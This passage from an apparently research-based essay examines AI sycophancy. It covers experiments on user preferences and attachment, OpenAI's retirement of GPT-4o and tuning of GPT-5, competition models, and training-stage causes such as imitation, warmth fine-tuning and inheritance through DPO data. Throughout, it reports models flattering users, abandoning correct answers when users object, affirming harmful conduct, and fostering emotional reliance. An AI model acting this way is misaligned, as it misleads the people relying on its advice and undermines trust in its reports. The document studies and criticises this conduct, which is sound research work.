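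About 23% of all participants grew more attached to the model while coming to like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version rather than a distant one. A developer that counted only return visits could mistake this attachment for satisfaction.

The two trials differ on whether the initial appeal lasts. Sycophantic replies still seemed more helpful after three weeks, whereas the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their advantage in engagement and never had one in helpfulness. Both results can be right, because the trials used different models and behaviours. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking in the long run, but this conclusion may not apply to sycophancy.

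Repeated use can also change attitudes by itself. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model used personal information from a survey or earlier conversations, while another started afresh each day. Repeated exposure, rather than personalisation, accounted for most of the change in how close people felt to the model and how useful and competent they thought it was. Researchers who followed only users of a flattering assistant could therefore attribute to flattery an attachment that would have formed anyway.

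### When flattery might help

A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that sycophancy is always bad for users. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes the group's plan to find out how much sycophancy suits which people. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance in the wording. They are varying both and measuring the effect on people's opinions and decisions. The experiment is still under way, and the article reports no results.

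People can rely on AI too little as well as too much. A new employee who lacks confidence might make better use of good advice if it came with encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a plain answer more.

In principle, a distorted answer could help a user, but only if an honest one couldn't earn the same trust. Suppose someone thinks their house is worth $300,000 when it is worth $400,000. A blunt assistant says $400,000, but the owner distrusts it and moves only 20% of the way, to $320,000. A sycophantic assistant says $370,000, and the owner trusts it enough to move 60% of the way, to $342,000, which is closer to the true value. But if the assistant could earn that same trust by saying $400,000 kindly, the owner would reach $360,000.

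Matching could also go wrong if developers measure its success by user satisfaction. The people who enjoy flattery most would then get the most of it, and they may be the ones who already rely on AI too much. The MIT group plans to judge matches partly by the quality of people's decisions, but developers can rarely observe that.

### What developers gain and lose

None of these studies measured developers' income or whether people came back of their own accord. In the *Science* experiments, participants only said how likely they were to use the model again. In the three-week trial, drop-out did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models. This is weak evidence against a retention benefit, because participants earned money for their sessions and a bonus for finishing, which gave them a good reason to keep talking to a model they disliked.

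Evidence from real products is more closely tied to developers' income, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of flattery. The gains in engagement at Chai and Meta, for example, could have come from better or livelier conversation.

The costs are visible in a few cases, though nobody has totaled them. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update after complaints. Lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers have named Character.AI and OpenAI. These lawsuits concern more than sycophancy and don't prove that the products caused the deaths, but defending against them is expensive. Most of the cost of regulation is yet to come. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm" and propose that regulators require audits before a model's release.

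The gains from flattery tend to come before the costs, so a manager with quarterly targets could favour it even if it lost the company money in the end.

Whether the gains outweigh the costs probably depends on what the company sells. The gains and costs in the table are inferred from how each kind of product makes money, and only the last column contains measured effects.

| Product | Possible gain from flattery | Possible cost | Related measurement |
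|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription assistant | Users who like and trust it renew | Lost trust after bad answers; longer chats use more computing without raising a fixed fee | Higher stated intention to return, compared with a disapproving model |
| Product funded by advertising | More visits and longer chats leave room for more adverts | Advertisers may avoid a product with a bad reputation | None in these studies |
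| Companion app | Users pay largely to feel liked and understood | Lawsuits and age restrictions, especially where users are young or vulnerable | More attachment and more interest in future companionship after a month with relationship-seeking AI |
| Business assistant | Employees enjoy using it, so the employer keeps paying | The employer bears the cost of bad decisions and may switch supplier | None yet; the MIT experiment will measure decision quality |

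In business products, unlike the others, the person who enjoys the flattery usually isn't the one who pays. An employee may like an assistant that praises a weak sales forecast, but the employer loses money on it and has a reason to test for accuracy before renewing the contract. Companion apps seem to have the most to gain from sycophancy, since their users pay for much the same feeling of being understood that it produced in the experiments.

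More flattery isn't necessarily more profitable, even for a companion app. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI produced the most engagement and attachment, while the most intense version put people off. If sycophancy works the same way, companies have a commercial reason to avoid extreme sycophancy but not to remove it.

The gain also depends on what competitors offer. If every other assistant flatters, flattery won't distinguish a new one. In the choice experiment, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or challenging version, so a company could succeed by serving them. A developer with most of the market has more reason to follow the majority's preference or to offer several styles.

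### "Perverse incentives"

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users' preferences create "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", because "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." Their experiments support part of this. People preferred the approving model to the disapproving one, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it, but they also became less willing to make amends. Their satisfaction was a poor guide to how the advice would affect other people, whatever the right amount of apologising is.

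The experiments did not measure engagement, however. The live chat ended after eight rounds for everyone, and nobody recorded whether participants used an AI more in the following weeks. An editor's summary published with the article says that companies designed sycophancy to increase engagement, but the study provides no evidence about what developers intended.

Even return visits would matter only if they brought in more money than the flattery cost the company and someone there acted on them. The article says in one place that developers "may face little incentive" to reduce sycophancy, but elsewhere it says without qualification that they lack such incentives. The complaints about GPT-4o gave OpenAI at least one.

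The results are stronger evidence about training than about the market. Participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and many of them were judging advice about their own conflicts. Training on such ratings can favor approving replies whether or not they raise revenue. Testing whether sycophancy is profitable requires a different experiment, in which a company randomly assigns users a sycophantic or an honest assistant and tracks their visits and payments for several months. The two assistants should be equally friendly, so that a difference in warmth can't explain the result.

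## What developers release, correct and restore

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a cruder version of that experiment when it replaced a flattering model with a less flattering one for all signed-in ChatGPT users. Some customers protested, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying users. The episode is evidence about a loop much slower than training, in which a developer chooses among candidate models, releases one, hears from customers and sets targets for the next.

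### Intention, tolerance and competition

Flattery can survive from one release to the next because somebody wants it. A product manager who thinks praise sells subscriptions may ask for more of it. Or people at the company may know that a model flatters and release it anyway, because fixing it would delay the launch or make the model worse at something else. They then tolerate flattery as a side effect, even if it earns the company nothing.

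Competition could also preserve flattery without anyone deciding to keep it. Suppose ten companies sell companion apps, and none of the founders has thought about flattery. Three of the apps happen to flatter more than the rest and keep their users, while the other seven lose theirs and close. The remaining apps are more flattering on average than the original ten were, even though no app has changed.

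A company's internal instructions and targets would be evidence that it intended sycophancy or engagement-seeking, and test results that managers saw before a release would be evidence that it tolerated them. The competition explanation would need evidence that products failed because they flattered users too little.

In comments collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users blame its sycophancy on a deliberate business decision, some on its training, and some on the users. One user cited a line from what they took to be GPT-4o's system prompt, "you adapt to the user's tone and preference." If the line is genuine, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to adapt its tone to the user, but the agreement may have been an unintended side effect of this instruction about style.

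### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI began to train against sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, explains that a system prompt is easy to change but has less effect than further training. OpenAI therefore scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal.

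On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a sycophantic reply, GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was less common in the fast version than in GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are large falls, but OpenAI reported them itself. A model trained to lower one sycophancy score may also improve less on sycophancy that the score misses.

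In *Introducing GPT‑5*, its launch post of 7 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but adds that GPT-5 delivered other measurable gains. The post gives no figures for satisfaction. Still, OpenAI reduced sycophancy knowing that users might be less satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was flattering them on purpose, at least by that summer.

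The table lists what OpenAI did next. The dates and reasons for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its post announcing GPT-4o's retirement (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, replacing GPT-4o and four other models | A more useful model that is also less sycophantic |
| 8 August 2025 | Plus subscribers may keep using GPT-4o | Some paying users needed time to move their work, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth |
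| August 2025 | GPT-5 gets a warmer tone | Users found it too cold |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant gets a more conversational default personality | Smoother and more natural exchanges |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded in tone" | A tone that suits the context better |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models had better personalities |
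| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers | A better tone in follow-ups |

After the February retirement, software developers could still build on GPT-4o, and according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

### What users wanted back

The GPT-5 launch changed too many things at once to show which loss customers minded. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports complaints that GPT-5 was slower, gave shorter and less engaging answers, and allowed fewer prompts, even for paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced on Willison's blog (2025) that the component that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a question had also been broken for part of launch day, which made the model seem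 "way dumber". Some people may have wanted GPT-4o back simply because its replacement was working badly.

OpenAI's explanation mentions warmth and creative work but not agreement. Agreement may still have been part of what customers missed, because few people would ask for sycophancy by name. A customer who misses being agreed with might well say they miss the warmth.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, had people compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and explain their preferences. The evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o. The company summarized the difference as "GPT-4o is a sycophantic friend; GPT-5 is a polite professional." The evaluators were judging replies, not the usage limits or the fault on launch day, so the style probably mattered in its own right. But a sycophantic friend is both warm and agreeable, so the comparison doesn't show whether they liked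 the warmth or the agreeableness.

OpenAI then tried to restore the warmth without the flattery. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that Altman promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The updated model was to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests found no increase in flattery. That result depends on what the tests counted as flattery, because "good question" is flattery if the model writes it even when the question isn't good.

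By January 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were choosing GPT-4o, which suggests that customers did not want agreement above all. But this figure understates demand for the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it themselves. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is also a large number of people.

A blind comparison avoids some of these problems. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, often after talking to a chatbot without knowing which model it was. Those who talked to GPT-5.2 were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again than those who talked to GPT-4o, and they found it more useful and more enjoyable. But participants used the chatbots for decisions rather than companionship, so the result may not apply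 to the customers who missed GPT-4o most.

### Was sycophancy resilient?

A pattern is resilient in Pettit's sense if it returns after something disturbs it. GPT-4o's availability was resilient in this sense for a while. OpenAI removed the model, customers complained, and a day later Altman promised to bring it back. He also wrote that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to keep older models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o once few people were using it. Users' liking for the model therefore helps explain why it remained available for another six months.

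Most people use the default model, and OpenAI didn't undo the training that had made GPT-5 less sycophantic. The company says it restored only the model's warmth.

In 2025 users also complained about both too much warmth and too little. In April they objected that GPT-4o flattered them too much, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In August they objected that GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. In terms of Pettit's rolling ball, there seem to be posts on both sides, and they protect a moderately warm assistant better than a sycophantic one. But two episodes at one company are limited evidence, and they don't show how far apart the posts are. OpenAI might have been able to remove much more sycophancy without protest if it had kept the friendly tone.

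These decisions were also deliberate. Customers told OpenAI what they missed, and the company responded. Under Elster's strict conditions, GPT-4o's return therefore has no functional explanation, although reactions to its earlier replies were still among the causes.

### What training against sycophancy has achieved

Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on synthetic (artificially generated) examples can reduce sycophancy, according to Ye and colleagues. OpenAI says it later used a similar method for GPT-5, adding examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much and teaching the model not to.

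Such examples are easier to make for facts than for personal matters. A developer knows that muscle doesn't turn into fat, so it can generate thousands of prompts in which the user's opinion varies and the right answer doesn't. There is no such answer when a woman asks whether she was wrong to leave her brother off the guest list.

Reducing one kind of sycophancy, such as agreement, may also do little to reduce another, such as praise. In work reviewed by Ye and colleagues, Vennemeyer and colleagues found in 2025 that the two are separable in a model's internal activity and that researchers can increase or decrease each independently. This may partly explain why GPT-5 improved on OpenAI's test but was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice.

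Conlon and Schwardmann tested a wider range of models, sending 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each of 30 decisions, one message came from a user leaning one way and another from a user leaning the other way. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Each decision appeared with both leanings, so the models can't have done this just because the users were right. The share of supporting arguments has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise is small enough to be chance. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as a chatbot the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers found no significant trend in open agreement or flattery either.

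The trend across eight companies is flat, so as a group they don't seem to have made this kind of sycophancy much worse or eliminated it. One of them could still have improved, and the prompts differ from OpenAI's. Flattery also remains common on EUDAIMONIA's checks, which are deliberately difficult.

### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules against sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to the release notes, this section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even when they see it as a companion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to avoid sycophancy and not to foster engagement or reliance that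 isn't in the person's real interest.

A rule like this affects a model only if somebody trains or tests the model against it. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with its sycophancy score, at least for whatever the score measures. The rules are also some evidence that these companies don't intend their models to flatter, but the evidence is fairly weak, because a company can disapprove of flattery and still release the version users like best, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

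### The argument from competition

Competition can spread flattery even when companies have rules against it. If people prefer assistants that agree with them and can switch easily, companies with flattering models will gain users, who bring money and data for the next round of training. Companies with blunter models will then have to shrink, close or copy their rivals. A contributor to *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, thought OpenAI could conclude from the complaints about GPT-5 either that sycophancy is frightening and it should take pains to avoid it, or that much of a model's popularity depends on sycophancy rather than quality.

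Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want more sycophancy than they already get. Participants talked sometimes to an ordinary chatbot and sometimes to one instructed to be more sycophantic. In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in conversations with the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

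The researchers suggest that companies may already supply about as much sycophancy as people like. If so, competition wouldn't keep increasing it, but could still keep it at its current level. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered neutral and challenging versions for conversations about personal problems, a small majority still chose the sycophantic one.

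The same study gives a reason to doubt that assistants attract users by flattering them. On tasks with a right answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without it. On average, it also moved their choices away from their initial leaning, even though most of its arguments supported that leaning. Of 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82% had expected it to strengthen the leaning. The chatbot probably had this effect because it also raised points people had overlooked. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices were, on average, about the same as without any chatbot.

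Customers could therefore choose an assistant for its useful information and get the flattery only as a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. Participants were also more willing to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. However, these decisions were short and mostly impersonal, and the market for companionship may work quite differently.

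### Can competition reward honesty?

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, the economists Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model conditions under which competition makes AI systems more honest. In their model, a person must choose between two speakers, one informed and one guessing, who each want only to be chosen. They apply it to raters who compare chatbots' answers and to competing news outlets.

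Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Any year from 1800 to 1900 is equally likely, and the user remembers the date to within 25 years. One assistant has looked up the date, and the other is guessing. The user rejects any answer more than 25 years from the remembered date, so a guess of 1850 passes half the time and a guess of 1900 passes a quarter of the time. If the user tosses a coin whenever both answers pass, the guessing assistant does best by guessing near the middle of the range, where its answer is most likely to seem plausible. Hörner and Onuchic regard this as a form of sycophancy.

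The advantage disappears if the user favours the more extreme of two equally credible answers. The informed assistant then does best by giving the true date, and the guessing assistant might as well spread its guesses evenly over the century. In variants of the model, it returns to safe answers if the true dates cluster around the middle, or if it starts with the better reputation. So a trusted market leader that doesn't know the answer would pander more than an unknown rival.

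This proof that competition can sustain honesty requires users who want to find the informed assistant and who favour the less expected answer in a tie. Real users may do the opposite. Chatbot Arena voters tended to choose the more agreeable reply, even when the user's moral claim was invalid.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) also reaches the hopeful conclusion that users who can consult several AI providers can do nearly as well as possible if some mixture of the providers' aims comes close to their own. This can hold even if no single provider shares the user's aims exactly, because biases in different directions can offset each other. With sycophancy, however, the biases may all point the same way. If every provider gains by flattering the user, consulting a second one won't offset the flattery of the first.

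Users may also be unable to tell which assistant serves them best. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) assumes that they can, once they have gathered information and experimented. This assumption is plausible for someone who wants help with code and can run it, but a person could try two assistants for a month and still not know which gave better advice about a quarrel. In the paper's model, providers first commit to rules for conversation, and each user then picks the provider that is best for her. The paper finds an advantage in letting providers tailor their rules to each user rather than making them treat everyone alike. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, however, tailoring meant encouraging harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it.

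### Reputation and other targets

The same difficulty limits what reputation can do. An economic analysis of sycophancy published by Bowdoin College compares a provider of information to a professor, who would lose people's trust by falsifying data. The threat of losing trust works when people discover the falsehood. A programmer finds out quickly that the code an assistant praised doesn't run, and an employer eventually sees that the sales forecast was wrong. The woman with the guest list may never learn that her brother had a point. Reputation and the demand for accurate work should therefore discourage factual sycophancy more than social sycophancy.

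Companies also have more freedom than the argument from competition implies. A small shop that ignores its customers' tastes may close within a year, but the largest AI developers can disappoint some users and stay in business. OpenAI used this freedom after April 2025, when it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, penalised sycophancy in training, and eventually retired GPT-4o although it expected some users to be frustrated.

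Offering a choice of styles can also relieve the pressure. ChatGPT's users can now pick a friendly style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, so OpenAI can please those who miss GPT-4o without changing the default for everyone. These settings could bring sycophancy back for the people who enjoy it most. OpenAI reported that each of the four optional personalities it launched with GPT-5 met the company's internal standard on sycophancy.

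This evidence does not rule out that competition matters. OpenAI had little trouble making its default model less sycophantic while also making it more capable. A company losing users to a more flattering rival would face a harder decision, but no such case has been well documented yet.

### If measured sycophancy keeps falling

If sycophancy keeps falling on developers' own tests even though many users would still enjoy it, that enjoyment would be too weak a benefit to preserve sycophancy against a developer determined to remove it. Consequences might still matter, since OpenAI trained against sycophancy after earlier flattery had embarrassed it in public. The benefit could also have sustained sycophancy until the disadvantages outweighed it.

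If sycophancy survived only in forms that nobody measures, the result would be harder to interpret. Developers might have trained away only what their tests measure, in which case the rest could persist without benefiting anyone. Or the rest might persist because users enjoy it. A study by Rathje and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues describe, gives some reason to expect the second explanation. Validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer could probably correct the one-sided facts without annoying many users, but it might lose some of their goodwill by removing the validation.

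A developer could test why one of the neglected forms of sycophancy or engagement-seeking persists by starting to measure it and training against it. If that form declined and nobody restored it, neglect would be the better explanation. If users left and the developer brought it back, the form would have been persisting because it helped keep users.

It would also help to know whether the neglected forms of sycophancy grow as the measured ones shrink. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, filtering out harmful conversations replaced one harmful behavior with another because the ratings had not changed. If social sycophancy also rose after training against factual sycophancy, the training would probably still be rewarding models for pleasing the user. If social sycophancy did not change, there would be no need to assume such a reward.

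## Causes that do not depend on benefit

A model could flatter its users even if no rater, customer or manager had ever benefited from it. It learns first from text in which people agree with each other and soften bad news, and then from example answers, many written by other models. If these sources are enough to make a model sycophantic, approval and profit aren't needed to explain why sycophancy appears, though they may explain why it grows or survives.

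### Imitation

To predict text well, a model has to learn how people respond to each other. People who announce an opinion online often get replies from those who share it, and someone who describes themselves as a lifelong conservative will probably give conservative answers further down the page. A base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, may continue these patterns when a prompt contains a user's opinion, even though nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

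If imitation is enough to produce sycophancy, base models should already tend to agree with the user, and that tendency should change with their training text. But base models should be close to neutral if sycophancy requires raters' approval.

Early studies disagreed about whether sycophancy appears before RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only later models, trained to follow instructions, clearly agreed with the user. The two sets of models came from different developers and had different training data.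 The 2022 models may also have learned to imitate a polite assistant before RLHF began, in which case they were not strictly base models.

More recent base models do lean towards the user. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, small open models whose developers published versions from each stage of training, on the 2022 opinion questions. The base models took the user's side 71–72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and the finished models did so 92–94% of the time. About half of the final lean was present before the developers trained the models to act as assistants. That half may not come from human writing alone, since recent web text includes conversations with chatbots.

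The timing also suggests that the training text matters. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. In one prompt, a user admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong, and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

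For OLMo 3 7B, the difference jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after its developers had added instruction data late in pretraining. Apertus 8B gave way much less until its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, when the difference rose from 10 points to 27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way in the earliest version tested. These jumps are consistent with imitation, but a new stage of training usually changes several things at once. A stronger test would be to train OLMo 3 through the same stage with and without the instruction data.

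The format of the test also affects the results. Yao and colleagues let each model choose its own answer to a multiple-choice question before the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Most base models kept their answer. Huang and Cai asked moral questions and supplied the model's first answer, and in most of their training histories the model already gave way before any fine-tuning. A model may abandon an answer more readily if it would never have chosen that answer itself. Base models also don't play the assistant reliably. Yao and colleagues had to exclude one from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

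Imitation of ordinary people can't fully explain sycophancy, because finished assistants approve of users' conduct more often than human advisers do. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the three base models scored 41–53% on ELEPHANT, the benchmark of personal advice, and 75–84% after fine-tuning on example answers. If the increase still comes from imitation, the models are imitating answers that are more affirming than ordinary human advice.

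Yang and colleagues looked for such answers in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with users, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. Datasets with the highest scores also tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly detect cheerfulness.

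### By-products of warmth and obedience

Cheerfulness might itself cause sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this without ratings. They took real chatbot conversations, had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the result.

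The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user also stated a wrong belief, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

Only part of that 11-point gap is sycophancy. The warmer models' error rate was already about 7 points higher on questions that expressed no belief or emotion. The user's belief therefore accounts for roughly 4 points, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy. The gap also widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, even if they had not suggested an answer.

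The researchers checked several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning damaged general ability | Tests of knowledge and mathematics | Little change, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test |
| Fine-tuning weakened the safety training | Harmful requests | The warm and original models refused at similar rates |
| Warm replies were shorter and so less accurate | Adjustment for length | Still 7 points more errors |
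| Any change of style would do the same | The same conversations rewritten in a cold style | Errors between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than in the original models |

The cold models are the most informative check because they were trained on the same conversations by the same method. In the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), instructing models to be warm through a system prompt also raised error rates, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

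This is good evidence that sycophancy can be a by-product, because agreement increased even though nobody chose the warm replies for agreeing with the user. The source of the link between warmth and agreement is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that it comes from human text, in which warm people tend to avoid contradicting others. But developers had already post-trained all five models before the experiment, so the models could also have learned the link from raters. Repeating the experiment on base models would help separate these possibilities.

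The link may also depend on which warm replies a model sees. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful replies, whereas the table shows similar refusal rates. They ask whether the cause is warmth itself or the way researchers build the data, and they pair disagreeable users with warm replies that calm the situation. If warmth and agreement can be separated, training on kind replies that don't simply agree with the user should produce a warm model that still corrects people.

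Training a model to follow instructions might have a similar side effect. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) compared Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, with versions trained on instructions. The instruction-trained versions repeated the user's opinions significantly more often at every size. The paper suggests that the training data may not have taught the models to tell an opinion from an instruction. A model that has learned to do what users want might treat "I think the answer is B" as a request for B.

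It is plausible that the model defers to opinions because it confuses them with orders, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because instruction data also contain polite and agreeable answers that a model can imitate. A better test would add training examples that distinguish users giving orders from users only offering opinions. If the confusion is the cause, the model should stop deferring to opinions while still obeying orders. Wei and colleagues' synthetic examples did reduce sycophancy, but this doesn't identify the cause, since training against a habit can reduce it whatever its origin.

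OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last stage of training, which Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If those rewards came only from automatic checks, raters' approval can't have caused the increase directly. The other two measures of sycophancy did not rise as much in that stage, and nobody has explained the difference.

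### When a user's opinion is evidence

A model that is unsure of its answer can have good reason to move towards the user's. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time. A model that gives A a 60% chance should switch if the user says B, because B then has a 73% chance of being right. A model that gives A a 95% chance should keep its answer, because B's chance rises only to 17%.

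The calculation is simpler in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid \text{user says }B)}{P(B\mid \text{user says }B)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}-\ln\frac{P(\text{user says }B\mid B\text{ is right})}{P(\text{user says }B\mid A\text{ is right})}$$

The first term on the right is A's prior lead over B, and the second is the push from the user's opinion. Here the push is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which is larger than the unsure model's lead of 0.41 but smaller than the confident model's lead of 2.94. For an ideal reasoner, the push depends on the speaker's reliability, not on the size of the lead. A flattering model would give the user's view extra weight because it is the user's.

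Yao and colleagues measured leads and pushes in 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and compared the model's probabilities for each letter with and without it. The push was fairly similar for firmly and loosely held answers, but the lead was several times larger for firmly held ones, so the user's opinion mostly changed answers that the model was unsure about. This result fits the explanation that models treat users' opinions as evidence.

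Other results fit less well. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" is no evidence for B, yet it moved the models towards B at least half as much as a professor's statement that B was right. An endorsement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" should make B less likely, but the models still moved towards B. Much of the apparent deference may therefore be priming, in which mentioning an option makes the model more likely to choose it. The models moved most when a user insisted, although insistence is weak evidence that someone is right.

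These patterns were present in the base models. Ten comparisons between sentences, such as professor against unreliable stranger, went in the same direction in each base model and its finished version in 196 of 200 cases. In several model families, later training led the models to give more weight to both the user's opinion and the professor's. A wish to please the user would not explain why the professor also gained influence.

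Later training also increased the leads of the models' preferred answers by a factor of two to twenty, usually with little change in accuracy. A finished model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even though the user's opinion shifts its preferences just as much. Benchmarks that count changed answers can make overconfidence look like resistance to sycophancy.

The clearest sign that a model isn't weighing evidence is that its response to the same sentence depends on where the sentence appears in the conversation. The finished models adopted B on 12–52% of the questions they had got right when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Users who disagree after seeing an answer may be slightly better informed than users who guess beforehand, but this can't justify OLMo-2 giving up every one of its most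 firmly held answers.

Qwen2.5 behaved more sensibly, nearly always giving way on answers it was unsure of but only about a quarter of the time on those it was most sure of. Giving way regardless of certainty is therefore not inevitable in a fully trained assistant. These experiments tested only small models giving immediate, single-letter answers, so models that reason before answering may respond differently.

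### Inheritance from other models

Developers often have an existing model write the training data for a new one. If the older model became sycophantic because raters preferred sycophantic answers, the new model could pick up the habit even if no one rated its own answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote much of the example data in their study, and that they couldn't trace the influence of raters that far back. The sycophancy they found before preference training may therefore still be partly due to raters' approval of earlier models' answers.

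*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that one model can pass sycophancy to another. The paper examines the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of OLMo 3's training, which teaches the model from pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply. The developers assumed that the larger model's reply would be better, and nobody compared the two.

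The researchers asked factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give way as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained only on pairs written by these two models, with the large model's replies as the chosen ones, OLMo 3 switched 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies were the chosen ones, cut this to 0.6%. Both runs used the same replies, so the difference must come from which model's replies OLMo 3 learned to favour.

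The data contained almost no visible sycophancy. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected replies endorsed the user's view. Where only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen reply just 10.6% of the time, the opposite of what an ordinary preference for agreement would produce. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help, which suggests the signal is spread thinly across many ordinary replies.

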